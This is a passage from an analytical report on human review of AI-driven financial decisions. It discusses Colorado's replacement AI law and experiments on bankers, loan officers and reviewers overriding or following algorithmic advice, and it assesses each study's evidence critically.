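Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but it will never apply because the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to decisions from that date. In *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine cautioned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it.

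The law covers important decisions in areas including lending, other financial services and insurance. It applies when the software's output, such as a score or recommendation, is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. A bank therefore cannot avoid the law just by having an employee make the final decision based on a credit score. In this respect, the law is broader than a right limited to solely automated decisions.

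If the decision goes against the customer, the firm has 30 days to explain it in plain language, including the part the software played. The customer may ask to correct inaccurate data, and may also ask for "meaningful human review" of the decision. The law sets demanding conditions for that review:

- The reviewer must have the authority to approve, change or override the decision, and the training to conduct the review.
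- She must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and must not default to the software's output.
- She must have enough information to understand what the output is for, what its limitations are, what kinds of data went into it and which factors mainly produced it.

The last condition would help a bank analyst who sees only that an application has turned yellow. A regulator will find it harder to tell whether a reviewer has defaulted to the software. A reviewer who agrees with it in 98% of cases may be agreeing without thinking, or the software may be right that often. To find out, the firm would need to examine how she reached her decisions, or test her with cases in which it knows the software is wrong.

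Customers have this right only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase that the law does not define. The state's attorney general must adopt rules on human review by 1 January 2027, which may clarify the duty. A bank could plausibly argue that it is unreasonable to spend two hours reviewing a refused credit card with a $500 limit. The argument would be much weaker for a mortgage, especially if the applicant could correct the mistake with one document. For example, a bank's system might refuse parents on leave, but a letter from an employer could show what they will earn when they return to work.

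The new law would help Denise less. Insurers already subject to a Colorado law on algorithms and outside consumer data count as complying with the new law in their insurance business, so most customers in her position probably could not use the new law to demand a review of their price. The new law also excludes "differentiated product recommendations", which probably include the website's recommendation of a ten-year policy and perhaps Ray's recommended portfolio.

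Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so customers cannot sue under it. A firm that can correct a violation normally gets 60 days to do so before the attorney general may take it to court, though he need not wait if the violation was knowing or repeated. If a bank refuses a customer a review, the customer may therefore have to rely on the attorney general to take up the complaint, which is more likely if many people have the same one.

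The regulations under California's consumer privacy law let consumers opt out of automated decisions, but a business can avoid the opt-out by offering an appeal to a human reviewer (DLA Piper, 2026). Colorado has no opt-out. Many firms in California will presumably prefer appeals, since they then need a reviewer only for customers who object.

Colorado's right to review would have done little for the customers Robinhood wrongly approved. It applies only after an adverse outcome, such as a refusal or much worse terms, and permission to trade options doesn't count as one. The broker therefore has to look for wrong approvals itself, as FINRA's rules require.

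## German bankers with the final say over AI investment advice

FINRA and Colorado's lawmakers both want a person to be able to change certain automated outputs. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of this power on investment advice at a German savings bank. They gave 27 bankers the final say over an AI model's recommendations, then showed the results to the bank's customers. The bankers' final advice differed from the model's on 30% of recommendations but wasn't clearly better. Customers nevertheless followed the advice more closely when they knew a banker was involved.

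### How the bankers and the model produced the advice

The bank was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans. Investors earn interest if the borrower repays, but can lose their money if the borrower defaults. The researchers used past loans from a large online lending platform, so they already knew which borrowers had repaid.

The researchers trained a neural network on about a million of these loans. It predicted defaults from seven facts: the size and length of the loan, the interest rate, the monthly instalment, and the borrower's income, occupation and reason for borrowing. On loans outside the training data, 73% of its predictions were right. The researchers sorted the predicted chances of default into seven risk classes, from extremely low (under 10%) to extremely high (90% or more). They also had the model recommend investing whenever the expected payoff was higher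 than the value of keeping the money.

In September 2021, each banker judged ten loans, drawn at random from a set of 24. For each loan, they saw the same seven facts as the model, chose a risk class and recommended for or against investing. They then saw the model's risk class and judged the loan again. The researchers held back the model's own recommendation so that the bankers could not copy it. To encourage care, the researchers picked one first and one final recommendation from each banker and paid €10 for each that was correct.

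Seeing the model's risk class raised the share of cases in which the bankers' recommendations matched the model's from about 58% to 70%. The bankers' final recommendations were on average 3 percentage points less accurate than the model's, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that the bankers did not compromise the quality of the advice.

That conclusion is too strong for a sample of 27 bankers. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 8 points worse than the model to about 2 points better, so the bankers may have been just as accurate as the model or may have made the advice noticeably worse.

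The small average difference also hides many changes in both directions. Each loan had only two possible recommendations, so when a banker and the model disagreed, exactly one of them was right. They disagreed on 30 loans in every 100. For the bankers to finish 3 points behind, they must have avoided 13 or 14 of the model's errors and made 16 or 17 errors where the model was right.

This is perhaps unsurprising, because the bankers had no information about the borrowers that the model lacked. They could not ask a borrower anything, whereas Vanguard's advisers can ask Ray where the rest of his savings are, and Denise's agent can find out why she takes a beta-blocker. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether experienced staff can improve on a model by looking at the same data, but it is weak evidence about reviewers who can collect new facts.

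### What the customers saw

The researchers chose ten of the 24 loans to show to customers. For the version with a banker, they used the bankers' most common final advice on each loan. About 11 bankers had judged each loan, so customers never saw a mistake that only two or three of them had made. Customers read that the advice came from one bank manager who had worked with AI.

The bank had insisted that customers in the same group receive identical advice. Yang and colleagues also argue that a randomly chosen banker would be most likely to give a customer the most frequent advice. That is true for any single loan, but hardly any banker would give the most frequent advice on all ten. A banker with a 70% chance of giving it on each loan would have about a 3% chance of giving it on all of them. Real customers would therefore be more exposed to one banker's odd judgements than these customers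 were.

Even after this filtering, the bankers' version was no more accurate than the model's. Each was right on seven loans out of ten. These are the four loans on which at least one of them was wrong:

| Loan | Outcome | Model alone | Bankers with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business loan to a self-employed borrower at 18.25% | Repaid | Don't invest | Don't invest |
| Care worker's loan to pay off credit cards at 9.99% | Defaulted | Invest | Invest |
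| Care worker's renovation loan at 19.99% | Repaid | Invest | Don't invest |
| Engineer's renovation loan at 15.99% | Repaid | Don't invest | Invest |

The credit card loan is the most troubling case. The model rated it low risk, while the bankers' most frequent rating was high risk, which on the bank's scale means a 60% to 80% chance of default. At 9.99% interest, a loan that risky would lose money on average, yet the bankers' version of the advice still recommended it to customers.

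### How customers responded

In October and November 2021, research assistants recruited 137 customers at two of the bank's branches. For each of the ten loans, a customer could invest €100 or keep it. At least one customer in ten would win a lottery that paid out the actual result of one of their decisions. Customers decided first on their own and again after seeing advice.

The researchers randomly assigned customers to three groups. One group received the model's advice and knew that it came from an AI. Another received the bankers' version and knew that a banker had worked with an AI and made the final decision. The third also received the bankers' version, but the description mentioned only a banker. The researchers analysed 130 customers after excluding seven who had given the same answer throughout.

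The model and the bankers gave identical advice, including the risk class, on four of the ten loans. On these loans, customers followed the advice in 79.2% of cases when they knew a banker had worked with the AI, compared with 68.3% when it came from the AI alone. Before customers received any advice, their decisions already matched it in 65.5% of cases in the banker group and 68.9% in the AI group. Agreement therefore rose by about 14 percentage points when a banker was involved and was essentially unchanged when the advice came from the AI alone.

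A regression that adjusts for factors including customers' first decisions, age and attitude to risk estimates the effect of involving a banker at 15.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 25 points. The regression includes all ten loans but gives each combination of loan and advice a separate baseline. These baselines absorb any difference between the groups on the six loans where the groups received different advice. The estimate therefore rests on the same four loans as the simple comparison and should not count as independent confirmation.

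The effect was 21 points for loans that the advice rated as riskier than moderate, and 9 points for the rest. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely more on a banker when they are uncertain, but both estimates are so imprecise that the difference could be due to chance.

### Why a banker made a difference

Customers did not follow advice more closely when it was described as coming from a banker and an AI than when the same advice was described as coming from "a banker". The estimated difference was about 5 points in favour of the banker alone, but it was not statistically significant. This is evidence against the explanation that customers expected a banker and an AI to make better decisions together than either would alone. The banker's involvement seems to have mattered, and mentioning the AI seems to have added nothing. The result does not show how customers would respond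 to purely human advice, because the bankers had used the AI.

Differences in the descriptions customers read complicate the comparison with the AI. Both groups with a banker read that the banker's commission created no incentive to mislead them. The AI group read that the software was meant to help them with their decisions, but nothing about whether anyone stood to profit from its advice. Some customers with a banker may have responded to the assurance about commission as much as to the banker. Many firms could not honestly give that assurance, since the typical European intermediary earns commission on sales.

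In 2024, the researchers ran an online experiment without this difference. All 87 German speakers they analysed saw the bankers' version of the advice, but half believed it came from an AI and half that it came from a banker who had used one. Both groups read that the advice was right about 70% of the time, and neither read anything about the banker's pay. Participants followed the advice in 71% of cases when they believed a banker was involved and 65% when they did not, a gap of about 7 points after adjustment. This is roughly half the effect in the bank, though neither experiment is precise enough to show that the true effects differ.

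Before they learned who their adviser was, participants guessed how often each kind of adviser would be right. The average guess was 76% for a banker with an AI, 69% for an AI and 65% for a banker. These guesses did not predict how closely people followed the advice. The researchers instead point to emotional trust, measured by asking how comfortable and content participants felt about relying on the adviser. Participants who had been unsure of their own decisions reported more of this trust when a banker was involved, and people who reported more of it followed the advice more often. The researchers attribute about 4 points of extra reliance among unsure participants to this added trust, and found no such effect among confident ones.

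This explanation is plausible but less certain than the finding that a banker increases reliance. Participants rated their trust after making their final decisions, so those who had followed the advice may have reported feeling comfortable partly because they had followed it. The researchers also tested five possible explanations on only 87 people, which makes it more likely that one would stand out by chance. Across all participants, a banker raised emotional trust and trust in the adviser's expertise by about the same amount, and neither increase was statistically significant.

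Greig and colleagues found something similar at Vanguard, where good advisers kept clients in an automated service without changing its returns. In both cases, having a person involved changed how customers responded to the software but had little effect on its results.

### Whether the customers were better off

Yang and colleagues report that customers advised by both a banker and an AI earned about 45% more after the advice than customers advised by an AI alone. This figure depends heavily on how the researchers calculated it.

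The regression again uses separate baselines for each loan and its advice, so the comparison rests on the four loans with identical advice. That advice was correct on all four, so customers who followed it more closely were bound to earn more. The result therefore cannot show what happens when a banker's involvement leads customers to follow incorrect advice.

The 45% also comes from a regression on the logarithm of the payoff, which gives total losses a very heavy weight. Keeping €100 scores about 4.6, and losing it all scores zero. The 45% corresponds to an estimated difference of 0.371 between the groups. Avoiding a total loss in eight more of every 100 decisions would produce that difference, but would be worth an average of only €8 per €100 decision.

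Across all three groups, the average payoff fell from €115 to €111 after customers received advice. Both versions of the advice rejected the business loan at 18.25%, which would have turned €100 into €231 over five years. Ten loans are too few to show that the advice was bad in general, and payoffs also became less variable. However, the number of correct recommendations doesn't reflect that some mistakes cost customers far more than others.

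A simple calculation shows when greater reliance helps. Let *q* be the chance that the advice is correct and *f* the chance that a customer follows it, and suppose customers are equally likely to follow good and bad advice. They decide correctly if they follow good advice or reject bad advice, so their chance of a correct decision is

*qf* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)

If the advice is right 70% of the time and customers follow it 68.3% of the time, they make about 57 correct decisions in 100. If a banker's involvement raises the rate at which they follow it to 79.2%, they make nearly 62. They follow good advice about eight more times in 100, but they also follow bad advice about three more times. Following the advice more often would not help if it were right only half the time, and would do harm if it were right less often than that.

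A banker can also reduce accuracy and still leave customers better off overall. In this example, the benefit disappears if the banker's advice is right only 62.5% of the time, which is 7.5 points below the model. A drop that large is just within the range of results compatible with the bankers' performance, so the experiment does not rule out that involving a banker would bring customers no benefit, even before counting the cost of the banker's time.

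Yang and colleagues warn that customers may rely too much on a banker when the underlying advice is poor. For example, both versions recommended the credit card loan, so anyone who accepted it because a banker was involved would have lost the whole €100. Banks therefore need separate evidence that their reviewers correct such errors. Other experiments test directly whether reviewers do this.

### Comparing AI, human and combined advice

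Earlier evidence from Canada suggests the same but is weak. In *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024), the Ontario Securities Commission and the Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation, asked Canadians to divide a hypothetical $20,000 between shares, fixed income and cash. Participants saw a suggested split from a human adviser, an AI tool or a human using an AI tool. Some were shown a sound suggestion and others an unsound one.

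Participants stayed closest to the suggestion when it came from a human using AI. Their choices deviated from it 6% less than those of people advised by AI alone, and 9% less than those of people advised by a human alone. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the Ontario Securities Commission cautions that they may be due to chance. The participants also weren't dealing with a real bank or risking real money. The study therefore adds little support for the German finding, but doesn't contradict it.

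Other research shows that people will follow AI advice even when no banker is involved. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension between 11 funds, with a bonus that depended on how the portfolio performed in a simulation. The participants then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their choices. The experiment took place in spring 2024 and used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

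The two models received the same information about the funds but recommended very different portfolios. One recommended putting 30% of the money into a fund in the highest risk category, while the other recommended putting 5% into that fund. The researchers randomly chose which recommendation each participant saw. They then placed every final portfolio on a scale where 0 was the cautious recommendation and 1 was the aggressive one. On average, people who saw the aggressive recommendation ended up 0.37 higher on this scale than people who saw the cautious one, so about 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over into people's choices.

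Most participants combined the AI's advice with their own judgement. About 81% changed their portfolios, and nearly all of these moved towards the recommendation, typically by about half the suggested amount. Some of the resistance to the advice was misplaced. Only 3% of participants had initially chosen a portfolio that was at least as good as the recommendation on both risk and expected return, but 27% believed they had.

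This experiment had no human adviser, so it cannot show whether a person would have influenced customers more. But it shows that a firm's choice of model can change how much risk its customers take, even if few of them follow the advice in full. An adviser who reviews portfolios one at a time would not notice this, but the firm can detect it by testing several models on the same invented customers before choosing one.

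### Chatbots and paid advisers

The strongest challenge to the idea that people need a human adviser to persuade them is a University of Bayreuth study, *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026). Online participants chose between two fictitious funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. One fund charged 2 units of experimental money per purchase and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value. In each of six periods, participants had 100 units to save and first decided how much to invest.

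Which fund is better depends on the amount invested. If someone invests 50 units per period, the fund with the lower purchase cost leaves (50 − 2) × 0.91, or 43.7 units before any growth, and the other fund leaves (50 − 6) × 0.97, or 42.7. If they invest 100 units, the second fund is better, leaving 91.2 units compared with 89.2. Both funds follow the same index, so neither market movements nor the investor's attitude to risk changes which fund is better for a given amount.

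Some participants chose without help, and 63.7% of them picked the better fund. Others exchanged messages with an adviser before choosing. The adviser was either a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to promote one of the funds, or a person who earned £2.50 if the participant picked a particular fund. Advisers were randomly assigned to promote either the better or the worse fund.

| Adviser | Picked the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Picked the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
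|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with a neutral description | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot described as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Paid adviser without professional experience | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Paid professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbots steered people more strongly than the paid advisers without professional experience did, toward both better and worse choices. The comparison with professionals is less certain, because only 200 participants dealt with one. When the adviser promoted the worse fund, the gap between professionals and chatbots was small enough to be due to chance. Greubel and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Christoph Merkle, in which participants were more likely to follow ChatGPT's investment recommendations than a financial professional's.

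The two experiments tested different kinds of AI advice, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the German bank's, where customers barely moved towards the AI's advice on the loans that allow a clean comparison. The bank's customers saw a risk class and a recommendation, while the chatbot in Bayreuth could argue for a fund and answer questions about it. Greubel and colleagues had another AI model rate the conversations, and it rated the chatbot's advice as more persuasive than the human advisers'. The difference in persuasiveness accounted for much of the difference in success, although the analysis was exploratory.

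The German customers read that their banker had no reason to mislead them, while the Bayreuth participants knew that their human adviser might profit from their choice. Because every human adviser in Bayreuth earned a commission, the experiment cannot show how much this knowledge weakened the advisers' influence. None of the Bayreuth participants dealt with a person who openly used AI, so it is unclear whether such an adviser would have been more persuasive than the chatbot alone.

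Telling people about the conflict of interest did little to protect them from the chatbot. Participants who used the "bank's" chatbot knew that the bank might earn a bonus from their choice, though not which fund would trigger it, and they followed the chatbot about as readily as people who had received no such warning. Even participants who would probably have chosen well alone could be misled. Among those who had invested enough for the fund with the lower percentage fee to be better, 88% picked it without advice, but only 48% did when a chatbot promoted the wrong fund.

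A firm could prevent this mistake without having an adviser review every conversation. Greubel and colleagues propose that a firm not recommend a product if another available product offers the same benefits and never leaves the customer worse off, unless the firm documents a reason specific to that customer. Software can compare the fees before the chatbot recommends anything, and a person can then examine the exceptions. But most products differ in more than their fees, so this check would catch only the clearest cases.

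They also suggest that unusually low customer satisfaction could prompt an audit or a human review. In their experiment, people who used the neutrally described chatbot rated its advice 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. A firm with thousands of ratings might notice a difference of that size between two products, but it could not tell from one customer's rating whether the chatbot had misled that person.

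## Experiments on whether reviewers correct bad recommendations

Yang and colleagues studied 27 bankers, who changed many of the model's recommendations without clearly improving them. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, ran a much larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, examined whether such professionals stop an AI from discriminating when they have the final say.

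### A lending task with a fair and a discriminatory AI

To create a set of borrowers, the researchers had 528 members of the public in the two countries play a game in February 2023 that stood in for taking out a loan. Each player received 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, which a project turned into 300 units. Players could then send back any amount, including nothing, and returned 108 units on average. The game therefore measured whether people chose to repay, while real borrowers often default because they cannot afford to repay.

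The researchers used the results to train two models to predict who would repay well. The "fair" model used a player's age, education, income and interview score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" model also used gender and nationality. The generic model got 91.7% of its predictions right and the fair model 84.5%, but both figures may be too high because the researchers did not keep a separate set of players for a final test. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

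In the summer of 2023, 705 banking professionals acted as lenders. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned whatever one of the chosen applicants had sent back in the game. The other 706 participants worked in human resources and chose between applicants for a job adding up numbers. About a third of all participants decided without help. The rest saw an overall grade for each applicant from either the generic or the fair model, and a plus or minus for each fact about the applicant. The researchers told users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told users of the fair model that relying on it would not.

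### How reviewers used the advice

Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either model than they earned from their own choices. But even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. As a result, they earned no more with a model than without one. They were also no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, despite what the researchers had told them about each.

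Participants who decided without help favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic model, participants discriminated against women and Italians.

A model can have this effect even when people follow it as loosely as they did here. Suppose reviewers without a model choose the woman in 53 of every 100 pairs of a man and a woman. If a model that favours men leads them to switch 8 of those choices to the man, they choose the woman in only 45 pairs. The results now favour men, although the reviewers kept to their own judgement in the other 92 pairs.

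Before the reviewers chose, the researchers asked them which kinds of applicant they favoured. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians preferred Italians. These preferences influenced their choices about as strongly with either model as without one. The researchers had worried that a prejudiced reviewer might use a fair model's recommendations as a baseline and adjust them more precisely towards the people he preferred, but they found no sign of this. The fair model did not remove the prejudice. Its developers had excluded nationality from the calculation, but the reviewer could still see it on the screen.

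Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, based on how little they followed the advice overall. This finding should not reassure a bank that uses a discriminatory model, because its reviewers could resist most of the advice and still pass on some of the discrimination.

Reviewers in other settings agree with software far more often. In Catalonia, staff who use a tool called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners will reoffend agree with it 96.8% of the time, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They see the tool's assessment first and press one button to confirm it or another to change it, which probably makes agreement easier than it is when reviewers choose between two applicants. Only 18% of the tool's predictions that someone will reoffend prove correct, but this figure is not directly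 comparable with the agreement rate, because the tool may be right about most of the prisoners it considers safe.

The lending experiment also did not test whether reviewers spot individual mistakes. The generic model discriminated against women but was the more accurate of the two in the researchers' tests, so a lender who overrode it for fairness might have lost money. A bank that wants its reviewers to prevent discrimination has to tell them what to do when fairness and expected profit conflict.

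### What the professionals said about overriding

The researchers asked 13 participants who volunteered about this in interviews and group discussions, and had them think aloud while repeating parts of the experiment. The participants distinguished their own biases from their employer's and society's, but they saw their job as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When their employer's interests conflicted with their own view of what was fair, they put their employer first.

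They also thought they could judge an individual case better than the AI could. They were happy to let it analyse data, less happy to let it guide a decision, and most doubtful that it could assess something like an interview. But they rarely learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well. They asked for more guidance on what to look for when deciding whether to override the AI.

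Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but their answers are a warning for firms that expect staff to protect customers from the firm's own software. Denise's agent already has little reason to ignore the prompt to sell her critical illness cover, and he would have even less if he saw his job as representing the insurer. The insurer would need to instruct him to put her needs ahead of the sale.

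*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report, recommends guidelines on when to override, a way for reviewers to record their reasons, and data for each reviewer on their own performance and biases. The experiment did not test any of these measures. The performance data would at least address the participants' complaint about feedback, and could reveal patterns that reviewers would not notice, such as approving borderline applicants from their own country more often than those from elsewhere.

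### Why reviewers may miss the largest errors

A firm might accept reviewers missing small errors if they catch the serious ones. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested whether they do, with 292 participants in Switzerland. Just over half were students at ETH Zurich, a leading technical university, and the average age was 24.

The participants predicted the percentile ranks of 20 American high school students in a national maths test. For each student, they saw nine facts, including the family's socioeconomic status, the student's favourite subject and how many of the student's friends were not going to college. They received a bonus for one randomly chosen prediction, and the bonus was larger when the prediction was more accurate.

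Participants could choose estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers selected the estimates so that the model's and the person's were almost identical for each student, and told participants that both sources were typically wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles. The researchers randomly assigned 108 participants to a group that had to accept the estimates and 184 to a group that could change them.

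The second group changed 63% of the estimates, so these participants were not just approving them. But their final predictions were off by an average of 18.0 percentiles, slightly worse than the 17.4 in the group that could not change anything. The difference was statistically significant.

The researchers then looked at the least accurate quarter of the estimates, which were wrong by at least 26 percentiles. Participants changed 60% of these, compared with 64% of the others. Their changes averaged 9.6 percentiles for the large errors and 11.3 for the smaller ones. These gaps are also modest, but reviewers who guarded against the worst errors would have changed those estimates more often and by larger amounts.

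A likely reason is that an estimate can look reasonable even when it is far off. For example, a student whose data all looked promising might have a terrible day and finish at the 35th percentile. If the model predicted the 70th, a participant who saw the same data would find that estimate reasonable, although it is 35 percentiles too high. This would explain why participants were no better at finding large errors, but not why they changed those estimates less often. That may be partly because they were also less inclined to change very high or very low estimates.

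The same problem arises with Denise's ten-year policy, which looks sensible to anyone who knows only what is on the form.

Being able to change the estimates made people more willing to use the model. Participants chose it over the other person in 66% of cases when they had to accept its estimates, and 7 percentage points more often when they could change them. They also rated their confidence in their predictions higher when they could change the estimates, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41. Their predictions were slightly less accurate, however, so a firm should not treat its reviewers' confidence as evidence that review works.

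Sele and Chugunova note that experts might make better changes than their participants did, but argue that experts might also rely less on good recommendations and so be less accurate. The experiment cannot show which effect is stronger.

### Warnings and responsibility

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias. Two possible responses are to tell reviewers that the software makes mistakes and to remind them that they are responsible for the decision. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tried both at the University of Graz in Austria with 93 participants, 90% of whom were full-time students, mostly of psychology.

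The participants imagined that they worked in human resources. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants with the help of a dashboard. Its first page rated the applicants' suitability. From there, participants could open pages on each applicant's education, abilities and personality, and from those pages, transcripts of a chatbot asking applicants about their personality. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could discover these mistakes only by opening the applicants' pages.

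The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three sets of instructions. The first explained how the dashboard worked. The second added that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. The third instead added that data protection law obliged participants to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

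Only the warning about errors led people to check more, and only on some measures. For the first job, people who received the warning opened an average of 15 detailed pages about the applicants, compared with 8 for people with the basic instructions. For the second job, they spent 32 seconds on the chatbot transcripts, compared with 15 for people with the basic instructions. People reminded of their responsibility reported feeling more responsible, but did not check significantly more than those with the basic instructions.

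Neither message led to significantly better choices:

| Instructions | Suitable applicants chosen for the first job (out of 5) | Suitable applicants chosen for the second job (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Reminder of responsibility | 4.16 | 4.19 |

Several things may explain why the extra checking did not help more. People with the basic instructions already chose more than four of the five suitable applicants, which left little room for improvement. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. For the second job, the significant increase in checking was in the transcripts, which did not contain the planted errors. A general warning that the software can be wrong may lead reviewers to check the wrong place. With a specific warning, such as "The system often fails to recognise older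 Austrian degrees", they would have known where to look.

Across all the groups, participants who opened more of the applicants' pages chose better. However, the people who checked most may also have been the most able or motivated, which weakens the evidence that checking itself helped. The warning raised participants' ratings of the quality of their own decisions to 4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72 for people with the basic instructions, although those who were warned had not chosen significantly better.

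The result for responsibility is less conclusive than the one for warnings. Participants in any experiment expect someone to evaluate them, so those given the basic instructions may already have felt quite responsible. Kupfer and colleagues also cite earlier research in which holding people accountable for how they reached a decision improved their performance, but holding them accountable for the outcome did not. A bank might therefore improve an adviser's decisions more by asking her to record which facts she checked than by reminding her that she will be blamed if a client loses money.

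Letting people experience the software's mistakes may work better than describing them. *Check the box!* cites earlier studies of industrial control tasks in which people who saw a system fail during training relied on it less afterwards. Relying less is an improvement only when the system is wrong, so training also has to include cases where the system is right. Adding a second reviewer may help less than many firms expect. In another earlier study, crews who made decisions together were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

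### Advisers who recommend what they own

Even advisers who notice a bad recommendation may replace it with one that suits themselves. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, surveyed 190 private banking advisers in Western Europe. They had about 11 years' experience on average, and many of their clients were very rich.

On average, the advisers held 41% of their own portfolios in shares, while their clients held 28%. Advisers who held a higher proportion in shares tended to have clients who did too. When an adviser's proportion was one standard deviation above average, the clients' proportion was about 0.3 standard deviations above average. The relationship for bonds was nearly as strong. Both relationships weakened with age and experience.

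The researchers interpret this as projection, meaning that advisers assume their clients share their own preferences. It could also arise if clients who like risk look for advisers who feel the same, or if banks assign bolder clients to bolder advisers.

To rule this out, the researchers gave every adviser the same ten invented clients and asked them to choose one of seven portfolios for each. The advisers' characteristics had only small and inconsistent effects on their choices, which suggests that most advisers paid attention to the client. But advisers who took more risk with their own money were still more likely to recommend the portfolios with the most shares. This experiment is better evidence of projection than the figures for real clients, and it suggests a narrower problem. However, being impartial is easier with invented clients on a questionnaire than with a client one has known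 for years, and the Canadian research that Feng and colleagues cite found that advisers' own characteristics played a much larger role in real portfolios.

The researchers also had AI models make recommendations for the invented clients. In the 2025 version of the study, the average human recommendation was 3.68 on the scale from 1 (safest) to 7 (riskiest), and the AI recommendations were 0.19 to 1.15 points lower. The published version, described in King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), covers nine models. Most were again more cautious than the advisers and responded less to differences between clients. However, some newer models recommended more risk, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the advisers' overall pattern.

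The researchers estimate that £100,000 would grow to about £230,700 over 20 years under the average human recommendation, and to £189,100 under the most cautious AI. A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would reduce the first figure to £190,300, nearly eliminating the difference. These figures don't show which portfolio suits a particular client, since someone who would sell everything in a crash might be better off with the cautious one.

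The researchers favour having an AI draft the advice and letting a qualified professional override it. An adviser could plausibly correct a draft that is too cautious for a young client with a secure income. But the advisers in the study never saw an AI's recommendation, so the study cannot show whether they would correct its excessive caution or replace it with their own appetite for risk. In both cases, the bank's records would show an adviser raising the client's share of equities.

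A bank can separate the two by comparing advisers. If one adviser raises the risk for nearly all her clients and a colleague with similar clients does so for hardly any, at least one of them is probably following a personal preference. The bank should also be careful about giving the AI an adviser's personal details. When the researchers included these in the prompt, Google's Gemini also projected that adviser's preferences onto clients. A personalised assistant could therefore give an adviser a draft that contains her own bias, and she would be unlikely to object to it.

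### Loan officers' overrides

Lenders eventually find out whether a borrower repaid, so lending offers better evidence on real overrides than advice does. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu describes a field experiment from his paper *The Power of Disagreement*, in which loan evaluators made decisions with the help of an algorithm. Evaluators and the algorithm did better together than either did alone. The algorithm was very accurate, and the improvement came from a few cases where evaluators corrected its mistakes. Evaluators who disagreed too often made the decisions worse.

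The experiment varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. Showing the factors made overrides more accurate but not much more common. The factors helped most when they seemed to contradict the recommendation. For example, the software might recommend refusing an applicant while listing her steady income and perfect repayment record as the main factors. This gives the evaluator a specific reason to look again, which a general warning about errors does not.

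The overrides reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing the number of bad loans. Lu does not give the size of these effects in the interview, so it is hard to judge whether they justify the cost of the evaluators' time. But his results show that reviewers can improve on an accurate model under the right conditions.

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran a randomised experiment with 428 firms that let their business customers pay later. Unlike banks, these lenders are suppliers who want to sell goods. They all subscribed to a service that used a neural network to score their customers and recommend a credit limit for each. The researchers gave half of the firms a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit, and invited them to use their expertise and private information. The other half had no slider, but could still depart from the recommendations when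 they extended credit.

The firms with the slider moved further from the recommendations, and their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of the other firms' customers. The improvement came only from private companies with no public accounts and no social media presence, and the slider made no detectable difference to the credit risk of other customers. The firms' changes seem to have helped when they had information about a customer that the model lacked.

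They also used the slider to compete for sales. Where several suppliers were competing for a customer, firms with the slider took on worse credit risks but received more orders afterwards. This may have been a sensible business decision, since the model predicted only whether customers would pay late. It is more troubling when an insurance agent or investment adviser overrides a recommendation to win a sale, because the customer may bear the loss, whereas a supplier bears its own.

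### When overrides gain or lose money

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines a Chinese lender's loans to small businesses. AI made every lending decision from 2021 until mid-2023. A cap on interest rates then made it harder to charge risky borrowers more, and the AI refused so many applicants that the lender could not grow as it wished, so it hired loan officers to make the final decisions.

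The AI analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to approve the loan, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. An officer then meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who took the application. The officer can accept the recommendation or change any part of it. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved in 2024.

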